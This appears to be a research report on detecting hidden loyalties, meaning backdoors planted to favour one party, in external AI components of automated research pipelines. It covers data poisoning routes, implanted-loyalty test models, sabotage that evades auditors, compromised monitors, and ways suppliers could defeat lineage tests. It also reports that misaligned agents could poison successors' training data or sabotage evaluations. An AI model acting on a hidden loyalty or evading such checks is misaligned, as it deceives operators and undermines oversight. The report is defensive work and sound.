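# Detecting hidden loyalties in external AI components of automated research pipelines

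## What a hidden loyalty is and how it can enter a research pipeline

An automated research pipeline is a series of software steps in which AI models do work that scientists used to do themselves, such as choosing a question, reading the literature, designing a study, predicting which options are promising, running an experiment or writing its code, analysing the results and reviewing the write-up. The operator is the laboratory or company that runs the pipeline, and it seldom builds every part. It may rent a language model from one firm and download a prediction model from another. An *external component* is any model or AI service in the pipeline that someone other than the operator built or runs. A *specialist* is an external component with one expert task, such as ranking candidate materials.

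A *hidden loyalty* is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into an AI component, to advance the interests of one party, the *principal*. Most of the research literature calls this a "secret loyalty", and much of it concerns coups and other seizures of power using very capable general-purpose models. A research pipeline is a less dramatic setting, but it is convenient for the principal because a biased ranking of materials looks like a scientific judgement, and the operator hired the specialist component because it could not easily make that judgement itself.

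### Where outside models come in

Published systems divide research into different stages. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) separates idea generation, literature review, coding and experiments, and tables and figures, with writing as a later phase. *FARS* (2026) describes a system with four stages (ideation, planning, experiment and writing). Its agents pass their results through a shared workspace that people can inspect afterwards. It is easier to see where an external model enters the pipeline if the stages are divided more finely, into question, literature, design, specialist prediction, experiment or code, analysis and review.

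*Catalyst-Agent* (Chandrasekhar, Ock and Barati Farimani, 2026), for example, describes a pipeline that searches for catalysts that meet a user's success criteria for a target reaction. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, plans the work and calls the tools. For two of the paper's three reactions, Perplexity's Deep Research service searches the open literature and returns a starting list of materials, though GPT-5.2 can also consider others. Public databases supply the crystal structures. Then UMA, a model from Meta, estimates adsorption energies, which measure how strongly a molecule binds to a surface and serve as a stand-in for catalytic activity. GPT-5.2 compares the estimates with the criteria, alters the near-misses and tries again.

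The answer therefore depends on models from three firms. Nothing suggests that any of them is disloyal, but anyone who can influence the choice of candidates can influence the result. The team's own ablation indicates how much depends on that choice. With fully random screening, success fell to 13.3% and 16.7% for two of the reactions and to zero for the third.

*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a longer chain of 23 stages. The pipeline collects literature through API calls (requests from one program to another), and several agents act as peer reviewers near the end. Its code-generation stage tries an external AI agent first and falls back on simpler methods. Each stage has a contract that sets the format of its output and some minimum content. For example, at least two hypotheses must be labelled "falsifiable". These contracts will catch a malformed answer, but they won't detect that a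 well-formed answer favours somebody.

A hidden loyalty can also enter a pipeline through a model that reviews other models' work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop that included staff of frontier AI companies, reports that developers now use language models at massive scale to judge other models' outputs, for example to filter training data and grade solutions. A judge with a hidden loyalty could decide which data or findings go forward without producing any findings itself.

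### Two dimensions of loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for the problem and defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. It sorts loyalties along two dimensions, which Banerjee (2026) summarises in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* as activation breadth and action breadth.

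Activation breadth concerns the *activation condition*, the circumstances in which the loyalty changes what the component does. At the narrow end stands a single password or code; at the broad end the model weighs up every job for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth concerns what happens next. The installer may have fixed the action in advance, or may have left the model to work out what would help. For a specialist that ranks catalysts, the corners look something like this:

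| | Action fixed in advance | Action left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | When a job carries a certain project code, put the principal's material first | When a job carries that code, find some way to help: reorder the list, drop a rival or overstate a rival's uncertainty |
| **Broad activation** | Whenever the principal's material is among the candidates, raise its score a little | Look for an opening in every job, including jobs that do not mention the principal's material |

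Researchers have so far studied mainly narrow loyalties, while Banerjee worries most about the broadest ones. Authors also differ in how broadly they define the term, which causes some confusion. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) reserve "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme on an attacker's behalf with no specific trigger, and they judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to do this. Other authors count a model with one narrow activation condition as secretly loyal. Laboratories have already built several models that are secretly loyal in this second sense, even if no current model is capable of a secret loyalty in the first.

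The ambitious kind of hidden loyalty, in which a model schemes, is mostly irrelevant to specialist models. An attacker could benefit from corrupting a ranking model so that it gives one supplier's alloys a small, steady bonus, which the table classes as undemanding.

### What a loyalty is not

A hidden loyalty most closely resembles a fixed-trigger backdoor, in which an attacker trains a model to behave normally until a chosen pattern appears in the input and then to produce a chosen behaviour. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* distinguishes a loyalty from a backdoor by the fact that the attacker specifies a goal instead of a behaviour. To serve a goal, the model has to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, judge whether acting is prudent, and choose an action that suits the situation.

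Neural Cleanse, an established defence, looks for backdoors by computing the smallest change to an input that pushes a classifier towards each possible answer. An unusually small change is a sign of a trained shortcut. If the "trigger" is the model's own reading of the situation, there may be no such shortcut to find. However, only a limited number of parties would plausibly pay to corrupt a given component, while possible triggers are almost unlimited, so a checker who looks for loyalty to particular parties has a shorter list to check. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals for frontier models, or between 500 and 2,000 if every insider with access to training is included. For a catalyst specialist, the list would presumably include material suppliers, patent holders and the provider itself.

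Hidden loyalties and backdoors overlap, since a loyalty may activate only when a password is present and a backdoor may be triggered by a topic rather than a specific string. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) therefore describe a spectrum from fixed-trigger backdoors to general loyalties.

A hidden loyalty differs from an openly stated preference only in being hidden. If a provider's documentation tells customers that its model ranks the provider's own materials higher, the operator can discount the ranking or switch providers. Kwon and colleagues make the same distinction for directives that a developer writes into a model's published specification, because governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can at least influence those.

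Ordinary bias is harder to distinguish from a hidden loyalty because it too can favour one party without being disclosed, but nobody deliberately put it there. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) gave eight models from eight laboratories the same facts about a company's proposed investment and varied the two sentences in the instructions that told each model whom it reported to. The models also saw that the chief executive's $250,000 bonus depended on an earnings target, which cutting the investment could help to reach. When projected earnings fell just short of the target, models reporting to the chief executive raised their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points for models reporting to an outside auditor.

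The gap between those two figures is modest and statistically borderline (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test), and only five of the eight models showed a clear response under the chief executive. In a more telling follow-up on four models, which held the reporting line fixed, the response was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor and 4.2 points when it went to another executive. Nobody had told the models to favour anyone, so to an observer who sees only the recommendations, this would look much like a loyalty. But the favour follows the role described in the prompt and would pass to a new supervisor, whereas an installed loyalty stays with its principal whoever uses the component.

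Scientific predictions also contain many honest errors. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite a figure of 87.36% for how often the AdsorbML procedure, which Catalyst-Agent relies on, agrees with full quantum-mechanical calculations, so roughly one result in eight differs without any bad intent. Honest errors can also lean one way, for example towards materials that were common in the training data, and those materials may be someone's product. A lean towards one party is therefore evidence of a hidden loyalty, but proving one also requires evidence of who introduced the lean.

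### How a loyalty gets in, and what is known to have happened

A hidden loyalty enters the pipeline when the operator calls a component that was tampered with upstream, so no one has to break into the operator's systems. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main route, whether the data enters in the first broad training on large text collections or in the later tuning that shapes a model for its job. *Secretly Loyal AIs* adds another route, the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that a provider places ahead of every request. The paper describes a loyalty clause in plain words as unlikely there and a disguised one as more plausible. The customer of a hosted specialist usually cannot read the system prompt.

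It is still unclear how much poisoned data an installer would need. About 250 documents have been enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of up to 13 billion parameters. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a loyalty which carries over to new situations probably takes more, which would give data filters more to catch. But the same essay also reports a case where filtering failed. Researchers prompted one model to love the United Kingdom, had it write short answers to general questions, and filtered out every overt reference to the country. Other models that they fine-tuned on the remaining text still picked up pro-British sentiment. A mild sentiment is far from strategy on Britain's behalf, but it may be enough to skew the output of a component that only ranks things.

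Researchers have built loyalties into models in the laboratory. Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 language models with implanted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, that the models do not disclose when asked directly. One of the models subtly favours Russian interests when it analyses policy. Implanted behaviours do not always appear reliably, however. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a screening of 13 AuditBench models, in which seven showed their documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to elicit it and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. In the other six, either the implants were weak or the prompts failed to elicit them. Someone checking a model in practice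 would face the same ambiguity without knowing which behaviour to look for.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a deliberate hidden loyalty in a deployed research component. The best-known suspicious behaviour in a deployed model is that Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views on some political questions, which its developer, xAI, says was unintended. Banerjee and Aarne describe a case of deliberate poisoning in which a lone security researcher planted text in public code repositories in 2025, giving users a way around the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. That backdoor served no principal, but a hidden loyalty could be introduced the same way.

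### What a checker can see

How well a checker can look for a hidden loyalty depends on their *access level*. With the fullest access, the checker has the weights, the numbers that make up the model, and can compare the file with a published original, run the model as often as needed and study its internal activity. At the next level, the checker sees token probabilities. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some services return these probabilities with the answer. They show how close the second choice was to the first, so a slight push towards one candidate may be visible before it changes the ranking. At the lowest level, the checker sees only the returned text.

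A *black-box check* uses only a component's inputs and outputs. Components of the same pipeline often differ in the level of access they give. For example, Meta publishes UMA's weights, but a customer of Perplexity's research service receives a finished list.

In a hypothetical example, a pipeline sends 1,000 jobs a month to an outside specialist that ranks catalyst candidates, and the pipeline's operator has only the lowest level of access to it. The specialist has a hidden loyalty to a company with a commercial interest in some of the materials. That interest is at stake in 5% of the jobs, or 50, and the specialist skews its rankings in 40% of those, or 20, so the loyalty affects 2% of all outputs. The operator also has a *replica*, a second component, chosen to be independent, that repeats the specialist's jobs. An honest specialist and the replica would disagree on 10% of jobs, or 100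 a month, because both make mistakes and some rankings are close calls.

Suppose the operator counts disagreements and raises an alarm in any month with more than 115. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that this check flags an honest component. Chance alone moves the monthly count by about nine or ten either way, so an honest specialist will exceed 115 in about 5% of months. *Power* is the probability that the check flags a component that has the fault. If every tilted ranking shows up as a disagreement, the disloyal specialist produces 20 disagreements from tilted rankings and about 98 ordinary ones, for a total of about 118, and the check flags it in roughly 60% of months.

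The operator can trade the test's power against its false-alarm rate. Raising an alarm at more than 110 disagreements would lift the power to nearly 80%, but with a false-alarm rate of about 13%. False alarms also accumulate when the test is repeated. Even at a rate of 5% a month, an honest specialist has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Most of the difficulty comes from the 950 jobs in which the principal has no stake. In the other 50, the loyalty would raise the expected number of disagreements from 5 to 23, an increase that would almost never occur by chance. The operator can't single out those 50 without some idea of who the principal might be.

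## Finding the points in a pipeline where a loyalty could show

An operator that can't guess who the principal is can still work out where in its pipeline a biased answer would do the most damage and where a later step would expose it. The operator only needs to examine carefully how the parts connect, which doesn't require access to any model's weights.

### An inventory of external components

The work starts with an inventory with one row for each external component. Each row records the supplier, the exact version, the access level, the data the component receives, the decisions its output changes, and whether any later step in the pipeline would reveal a wrong output. In the running example, suppose each job contains 20 catalyst candidates and the pipeline runs detailed quantum-mechanical calculations only on the four that the specialist ranks highest. Those calculations could reveal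 errors in the specialist's assessment of the four, but nothing later in the pipeline would check its assessment of the other sixteen.

The data entry matters because a component cannot respond to an activation condition that never reaches it. If the operator strips project codes and customer names from its requests, a loyalty that depends on them stays dormant. Removing information does not work against a loyalty to a particular material, because the specialist needs the material's composition to rank it.

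Logs of real calls are a better basis for the inventory than the design diagram. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) notes that AI agents may choose their tools during a run, so the chain can differ from job to job. It also points out that a service which looks like one component from outside may contain a model, several filters and a review queue. The operator should therefore ask each supplier which other firms' models it calls. The supplier may not know all of them, because each party generally sees only the parts it manages.

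Faults can also compound along such a chain. In Neumann and Singh's illustration, an employee tells a workplace chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and another model writes a crisis response, so a remark about a stressful day ends up as a formal report. An auditor who tested the components one at a time could easily miss how the faults compound.

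Research pipelines have a similar weakness. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave Agent Laboratory, an open-source system that automates research, a list of 20 datasets and asked it to pick four. In 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it picked the first four on the list, even though the researchers shuffled the order every time. An external component that supplied such a list could steer the choice just by ordering the list. Testing each component separately would not reveal this, because the list would be complete and Agent Laboratory would have no hidden loyalty. Newer systems may be less prone to this, but the inventory should still record what the next component does with each output.

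### Six checkpoints

*Intake* is the check before a component does any real work. The operator can run trial jobs and, where the supplier provides a file, verify signatures and lineage. Trial jobs are fairly good at exposing a constant bias. Banerjee and Aarne rate systematic ideological bias as the least concerning form of subversion because standard evaluations detect it relatively easily. The same should hold for a constant bonus to one supplier's alloys, if the trial jobs include those alloys. Narrow loyalties usually go undetected at intake. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, direct questioning never exposed the loyalties that Lamerton and Roger trained into their models, even when the auditors knew the loyalty's broad structure.

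The second checkpoint is *each call*. A log of requests, reported versions, tool use and retries can show that a different version handled certain jobs, that a component asked for a customer's name it did not need, or that an agent ran an analysis five times and kept one result. Luo and colleagues tested how much such records help by asking an AI auditor whether automated research projects contained methodological faults, such as reporting only the best results. The auditor was right 51% of the time from the finished paper alone and 74% of the time with logs and code, though even then it flagged 30% of sound projects.

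Logs help less when someone has tried to hide the fault. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with full research records barely beat chance at spotting deliberately distorted research (0.59, where 0.5 is chance) and fully identified only 17% of the faults. The customer of a hosted specialist has even less to examine, because its log contains only the request and the reply.

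Checks on *single outputs* catch crude actions, such as a top-ranked candidate that fails the user's stated criteria, but they are poor at catching a tilt. Lamerton and Roger define a narrow loyalty as a rise in the probability of outputs that favour the principal whenever the activation condition holds, and nobody can see a change in probability from one answer. In the running example, only 20 of the roughly 118 monthly disagreements come from the loyalty, so an operator who investigates one at random has about a 17% chance of picking a tilted ranking.

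*Outputs in aggregate* show broad loyalties more clearly, because small biases in one direction add up while ordinary errors partly cancel. The operator can compare the totals with those of a replica or use matched pairs. The totals still cannot reveal loyalties that activate only rarely. If a loyalty depends on a project code that appears in three jobs a month, it can add at most three disagreements to a monthly count that varies by nine or ten through chance alone.

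At the *merge step*, the pipeline combines a component's output with other evidence, such as a second model's estimate or a database entry. If that evidence is independent, a large tilt can show up as a conflict even if it happens only once, but a tilt that only settles close calls produces no conflict. Averaging the inputs dilutes one component's influence, while a rule that drops any candidate with one bad score lets any component remove a rival candidate on its own. The operator should keep each input as it was before merging so it can trace a strange result to its source.

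The *later experimental result* is the strongest of the six because a laboratory measurement does not depend on the supplier's good faith, but it arrives late and covers only what the laboratory tested.

| Checkpoint | Narrow loyalty | Broad loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Misses it unless a trial job happens to meet the activation condition; may catch a tampered file | Catches a constant lean if the trial jobs involve the principal's interests |
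| Each call | May show a different version or odd data requests on the affected jobs | Shows little, since affected and unaffected calls look alike |
| Single outputs | Catches a crude fixed action | Misses a small tilt, which looks like an honest error |
| Outputs in aggregate | Misses a rare activation condition | Offers the best chance among the routine checks |
| Merge step | Catches a large tilt if the other evidence is independent | Catches repeated conflicts but misses tilts in close calls |
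| Later result | Exposes a promoted material that fails, but not a demoted one that would have worked | Has the same blind spot, but the failures build up into a pattern |

### Where a tilt stays hidden

Because of the blind spot in the last row, a loyalty is hardest to detect when it affects the choice of what to test. If the specialist promotes a weak material into the top four, the calculations soon show that the material is weak. But if it moves a strong rival from third place to seventh, nobody runs the calculations for that rival, so no later result contradicts the ranking.

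The operator can test some discarded candidates, but a small random sample will rarely include one that the loyalty wrongly demoted. At 1,000 jobs a month, the specialist discards 16,000 candidates. Suppose the loyalty wrongly demotes one candidate in each of its 20 tilted jobs. If the operator tests 20 random discards each month, it will find one of these about once in 40 months. Sampling near-misses works better. If the demoted rivals land in places five to eight, testing 200 of the 4,000 candidates in those places will find one a month on average, and adds 5% to the pipeline's calculations. One such find proves little, since specialists with no hidden loyalty also misplace good candidates, but it gives the operator a measurement it would otherwise lack.

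Decisions further upstream are even harder to check, because a choice of research question has no correct answer to compare it with. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that the faults of misaligned AI agents could be harder to detect in high-level decisions than in narrow operational tasks.

A literature summary can favour a principal by omission, for instance by leaving out the one paper that reports a rival's success, even if every sentence in the summary is true. Language models are bad at noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models both an original document and an edited copy. Three models found inserted lines with high accuracy, but their scores fell by 56.9% on average when they had to find removed lines instead. Models also did worse when less was missing, which is a problem for detection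 because a loyal summariser would have reason to remove very little.

Those models are old by now, but Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in AI judges that compare doctors' notes with transcripts of the consultations. They measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below an otherwise identical clean one. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, with 0.5 again equal to chance. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not produce usable detection. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the better of two methods built this way still caught only 36.9% of notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

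The same approach should also work for literature summaries when the operator knows which papers went in. The operator can also require the component to list every paper or candidate and give a reason for each rejection, so that there is a stated reason to check instead of an unexplained omission. Neither measure helps when the component does its own searching, because the operator has no list of what it should have found. In that case, the operator needs a second search from another source.

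Components that review other components combine both problems. A result that an AI reviewer rejects may never be tested experimentally, and an objection that it fails to raise is an omission. When an AI reviewer filters material for people, it also largely determines what they know about. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them after further automated filtering.

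A model that predicts the activity of materials the laboratory will make next week may greatly influence the work, but if it overrates one firm's materials, the operator can soon see the bias by comparing its predictions with the measurements. Someone choosing which component to give a hidden loyalty would therefore do better to corrupt the literature search.

### Loyalties that have to last

Some outputs deserve extra attention because they shape later models. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a loyalty meant to matter in the long run must survive when the model that carries it is replaced. A loyal model can favour its principal in many ways, but it can influence its successors only through their training data, decisions about how to develop them, direct changes to their weights, or the prompts and training processes that shape their behaviour. Defenders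 can concentrate their monitoring on these routes.

The essay discusses AI systems that build more capable AI systems, and Pistillo and colleagues describe a similar cycle in which misaligned agents could poison a successor's training data or sabotage the evaluations that would reveal the problem. A catalyst specialist could pass on a loyalty without planning to. If the operator trains an in-house model on two years of the specialist's rankings, the new model may learn the tilt in those rankings and keep it even after the operator cancels the specialist's contract.

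The argument has a gap, because not every installer needs the loyalty to reach later models through the operator's pipeline. One who works for the supplier can put it into every new version, and one who wants to win a single contract does not need it to last. So if a component does not try to influence later models, that is weak evidence that it is honest. The better reason to check training data and model-selection decisions most heavily is that a bias there remains after the component is replaced and affects every job the successor does.

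These checks often rely on AI models, which may also be compromised. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes, as a caveat to its own proposal, that a loyalty that has already spread may have reached the monitors. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to install a backdoor in a safety classifier. The classifier lost so little robustness that deliberate attempts to break it could miss the backdoor. The agenda recommends that evaluation tools come from a different source than the systems they evaluate.

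A different brand name does not make a checker independent if both products run on the same underlying model, which is another reason to ask suppliers which models their products call. Checks that involve no model are useful here because people can inspect them. For example, a person can read a short script that counts rankings to look for tampering. The operator can also test a checker by giving it deliberately biased outputs and seeing whether it flags them. These outputs should favour each plausible principal in turn, because a checker loyal to one company may still report bias towards others.

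### Dividing a checking budget

Suppose the pipeline in the running example has four external components and its operator can spend 60 hours a month on checks. For each component, the operator estimates influence, meaning the share of jobs in which a different output would change what the pipeline does next. The operator also estimates the chance that nothing contradicts an error. For the ranking specialist that chance is 0.8, because 16 of every 20 candidates receive no calculation. The other figures are the operator's judgements. The operator multiplies the two estimates for each component and divides the 60 hours in proportion to the results.

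| Component | Decision it changes | Influence | Chance of no contradiction | Product | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking specialist | Which candidates go forward | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 28 |
| Literature service | Which materials enter the list | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 16 |
| AI reviewer | Which results the pipeline accepts | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 13.5 |
| Activity predictor | In which order the laboratory makes the finalists | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.5 |

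The activity predictor has the second-highest influence but receives the fewest hours, because the laboratory checks its predictions anyway. Doubling either of the estimates used to rank it would still leave it last, but a small change in one estimate would reverse the order of the literature service and the reviewer.

The table doesn't account for how the operator later uses the outputs. If results the reviewer accepts also train the operator's next in-house model, the operator might double the reviewer's product to 0.54. The hours then become about 23 for the specialist, 13 for the literature service, 22 for the reviewer and 2 for the predictor. The factor of two is arbitrary, but a factor of one would treat bias in the training data as no worse than bias in a single job.

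The hours should go to the checkpoints where each component's errors could show. Checking the specialist takes aggregate comparisons and calculations on near-misses. Checking the literature service takes second searches, and checking the reviewer takes a person who reads a sample of the results it rejected. The predictor keeps its two hours even though the laboratory already tests it, because somebody has to compare the predictions with the measurements.

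## Checking the origin and the weights of a component

Having a component's files helps most at intake. Suppose the supplier of the catalyst specialist hands over the files and says it fine-tuned a well-known open language model on catalyst data. A hidden loyalty could have got in if an outsider swapped the file on its way to the operator, if an employee of the supplier edited the weights after training, or if someone put biased rankings into the training data. File checks are good at detecting a swap, fairly good at detecting an edit, and poor at detecting biased training data, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the main route.

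The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The order also matters because a lineage test or a scan is wasted if the file it examines is not the one the pipeline will run.

| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The operator has the file that the publisher listed | Whether that file was sound when the publisher listed it |
| Publisher's signature | Someone with the publisher's key signed this file, and nobody has changed it since | Whom the model serves |
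| Bill of materials | The supplier has put its claims in writing | Whether the claims are true and complete |
| Lineage test | The model resembles its declared base more than it resembles unrelated models | Whether the base was sound, and what the supplier did to it |
| Comparison with the base model | No small group of weights stands out from ordinary fine-tuning | What the ordinary-looking changes taught the model |
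| Backdoor scan | The scanner found no trigger of the kind it looks for | Other triggers, and loyalties without a trigger |

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so the operator can compute the hash of its copy and compare it with the one the publisher lists. A match rules out a swap in transit only if the operator got the listed hash from somewhere the attacker could not alter. If the file and the hash are on the same download page, someone who controls the page can replace both.

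A publisher can digitally sign a model file with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper on tampering with weights, recommends signing a manifest that records a model's origins, its relationship to earlier versions and any later fine-tuning. The paper mentions two existing schemes, the OWASP Foundation's AIBOM and C2PA, which began as a way to authenticate media and now covers models and training datasets too. It also notes that a signature shows who signed a file and whether it has changed since, but not whether the file is safe.

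A valid signature can't rule out a hidden loyalty, because the signer may have installed it. If a specialist model ranks alloys and its supplier has biased it toward an alloy the supplier sells, the signature only confirms that the biased model came from that supplier. An employee who alters the weights before signing also gets a valid signature. The signature is still useful in a later dispute, since the supplier will find it hard to claim that someone else made the file.

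The operator should record the model file's hash at intake and recompute it whenever the pipeline loads the model, because someone could replace the file after it has passed the checks. An updated version needs to go through all the checks again.

Model files can also contain ordinary program code. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with weights from hiding malware in a model file, where loading the model can run the attacker's code. Conventional malware scanners are the first defence against such malware. They are worth running here because hidden code could change a ranking after the model produces it, while the weights would still pass every other check.

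### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists what a product contains, and an AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. In May 2026 the G7 countries set out minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. These elements are voluntary, so an operator that wants them from a supplier should require them in the contract.

Voluntary disclosure leaves large gaps in the records of where models come from. Hugging Face, a site that hosts nearly three million models, has a field for the base model from which a model was derived, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the entry. More than 60% of models on the site have no documented parentage, according to a measurement cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

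Four kinds of entry in a component's list of ingredients are most relevant to detecting a hidden loyalty. The names of everyone who modified the model show who had the opportunity to install a loyalty. The base model shows what the component may have inherited. The fine-tuning data, with the source of each dataset, shows where biased examples could have come from. The file hash identifies the exact file that these claims describe. The list has no natural place for the supplier's commercial interests, so the operator has to ask separately whether the supplier or its investors have a stake in any of the materials.

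A dishonest supplier could falsify any of these entries, but some false entries are easier to catch than others. The operator can recompute the hash in seconds and can test the claim about the base model. It has almost no way to test the data entry, because a supplier can list ten datasets truthfully and omit an eleventh that contains the tilted rankings. A careful liar would therefore lie only about the data and the people who handled it. Honest suppliers can also get the data entry wrong, since they know only what their data vendors told them.

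### Testing the declared lineage

A lineage test checks whether a component derives from the base model its supplier declared. The operator needs this information if someone later finds a loyalty in a base model, because components derived from that model may have inherited it. A false declaration is also a warning sign, although the supplier may only be trying to avoid a licence.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that uses only a model's replies. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged, even on text unrelated to the new task, and the test relies on this.

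The tester first draws a set of short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation. Almost every model continues "To be or not to" with "be", so the tester can't use that prompt to tell models apart. The tester sends each prompt to the component and to the declared base, and records the first token each returns. The match rate is the share of prompts on which the two tokens are identical.

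A match rate means little by itself because unrelated models also agree fairly often. The tester therefore also measures the component's match rate with several control models, which have similar abilities to the declared base but are certainly not ancestors of the component. For each control, a z-test (a standard test for comparing two proportions) gives the probability of a gap at least this large between the two match rates if the component were no closer to the declared base than to that control.

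Running many tests increases the risk that one passes by chance, so the tester applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which tightens the thresholds. With ten controls and an overall limit of 5%, the smallest of the ten probabilities must be at most 0.5%, the next smallest at most 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. The tester concludes that the component derives from the declared base only if all ten pass.

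Suppose the catalyst specialist matches its declared base on 45% of prompts and the closest control on 38%. With 3,000 prompts, that gap is about 5.5 standard errors, and the probability that chance would produce it is far below one in a million. With 100 prompts, the same gap is only about one standard error, which chance would produce about 16% of the time. A truthful supplier could therefore fail the test because the operator used too few prompts.

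Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections of Hugging Face models, more than 600 in total. When the test used 3,000 prompts to select a parent from a list, 90–95% of its selections were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parent-child relationships. When the tester started with one suspected parent, as an operator with a declared base model would, the test found a similar share of true relationships and almost never confirmed a false one.

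With more prompts, the test found more of the true relationships, but it also began to pick up resemblances between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the parents the test identified in the more varied collection were correct. Someone testing a chemistry model needs other chemistry models as controls, because shared subject knowledge can otherwise look like shared ancestry.

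The format of the prompts can also ruin the test. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) applied it to 770 pairs of models and measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated pair. When they queried each model in the format its documentation recommends, plain text for some and a chat format for others, the AUC was 0.556, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. When they used plain text for every model, it rose to 0.988. An operator that mixes prompt formats could wrongly accuse an honest supplier of lying about the base model.

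Zhang and colleagues instead propose Stemma, a method that uses multiple-choice questions. For each base model, it selects 40 questions on which the model clearly prefers a wrong answer and still chooses it when the options are reordered. It also favours wrong answers that an unrelated model rarely gives. Shared unusual mistakes are stronger evidence of a common origin than shared correct answers, just as they are stronger evidence of copying between pupils.

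Stemma scored 0.967 on the same 770 pairs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it found 87.8% of the related pairs. It also remained accurate when the researchers changed the system prompts and text-generation settings. However, it requires a component that can answer multiple-choice questions reliably, which a specialist model trained only to rank catalysts might not be able to do.

Both tests work without the component's files, so they are also useful for hosted models. If the operator has the files, they can compare the weights directly. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA tool reads a sample of 100–300 MB from a model that might take up 15 GB, and compares four types of statistical patterns in the weights with those of known base models. They tested it on 13 models whose publishers had documented the parent model, and it picked the correct parent from eight candidates every time. It also raised no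 false alarms on 107 pairs of unrelated models.

These results are perfect, but the samples are small. Zero false alarms in 107 pairs would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 3% even if the pairs were independent, and many of them share a model. The tool also had trouble with less ordinary models. In a separate trial, it found no match for a model whose makers had expanded it from 32 layers to 48. One of the 13 came from a chain of merges between related models, and the tool correctly identified its family but nothing more specific.

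In a more worrying result among the 13, the tool named the right parent for a lightly fine-tuned version of Llama 2 but labelled the model a format-converted copy, because the fine-tuning had barely changed the weights. A small malicious change, such as one that adds a hidden loyalty, could look like a harmless copy for the same reason.

Comparing weights also cannot detect distillation, in which developers train a new model on another model's outputs. The two models then share no weights, so the comparison would find no link between them even if the training data passed on a loyalty.

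Some components have several parents because developers can merge the weights of different models. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) extend lineage testing to merged models with a method that returns a set of likely ancestors instead of a single parent. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of trials and had 2.1 members on average. For a merged specialist, the operator should investigate every member of the set, since any could have contributed a loyalty.

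Specialist scientific models pose a more basic problem because researchers developed all these methods for language models. UMA, which estimates adsorption energies in the Catalyst-Agent pipeline, returns numbers instead of tokens, so applying Nikolić and colleagues' test to it would require a new measure of agreement. The 37 base models in modelDNA's reference collection are also language models.

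A skilled supplier can also defeat these tests on purpose. Nikolić et al. and Zhang et al. tested only models whose owners were not trying to evade the tests. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that rearranging a model's weights defeats three of their four signals. But a supplier that installs a loyalty during fine-tuning has little reason to do this, because it can pass the tests by truthfully declaring the base model.

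### Comparison with the declared base model

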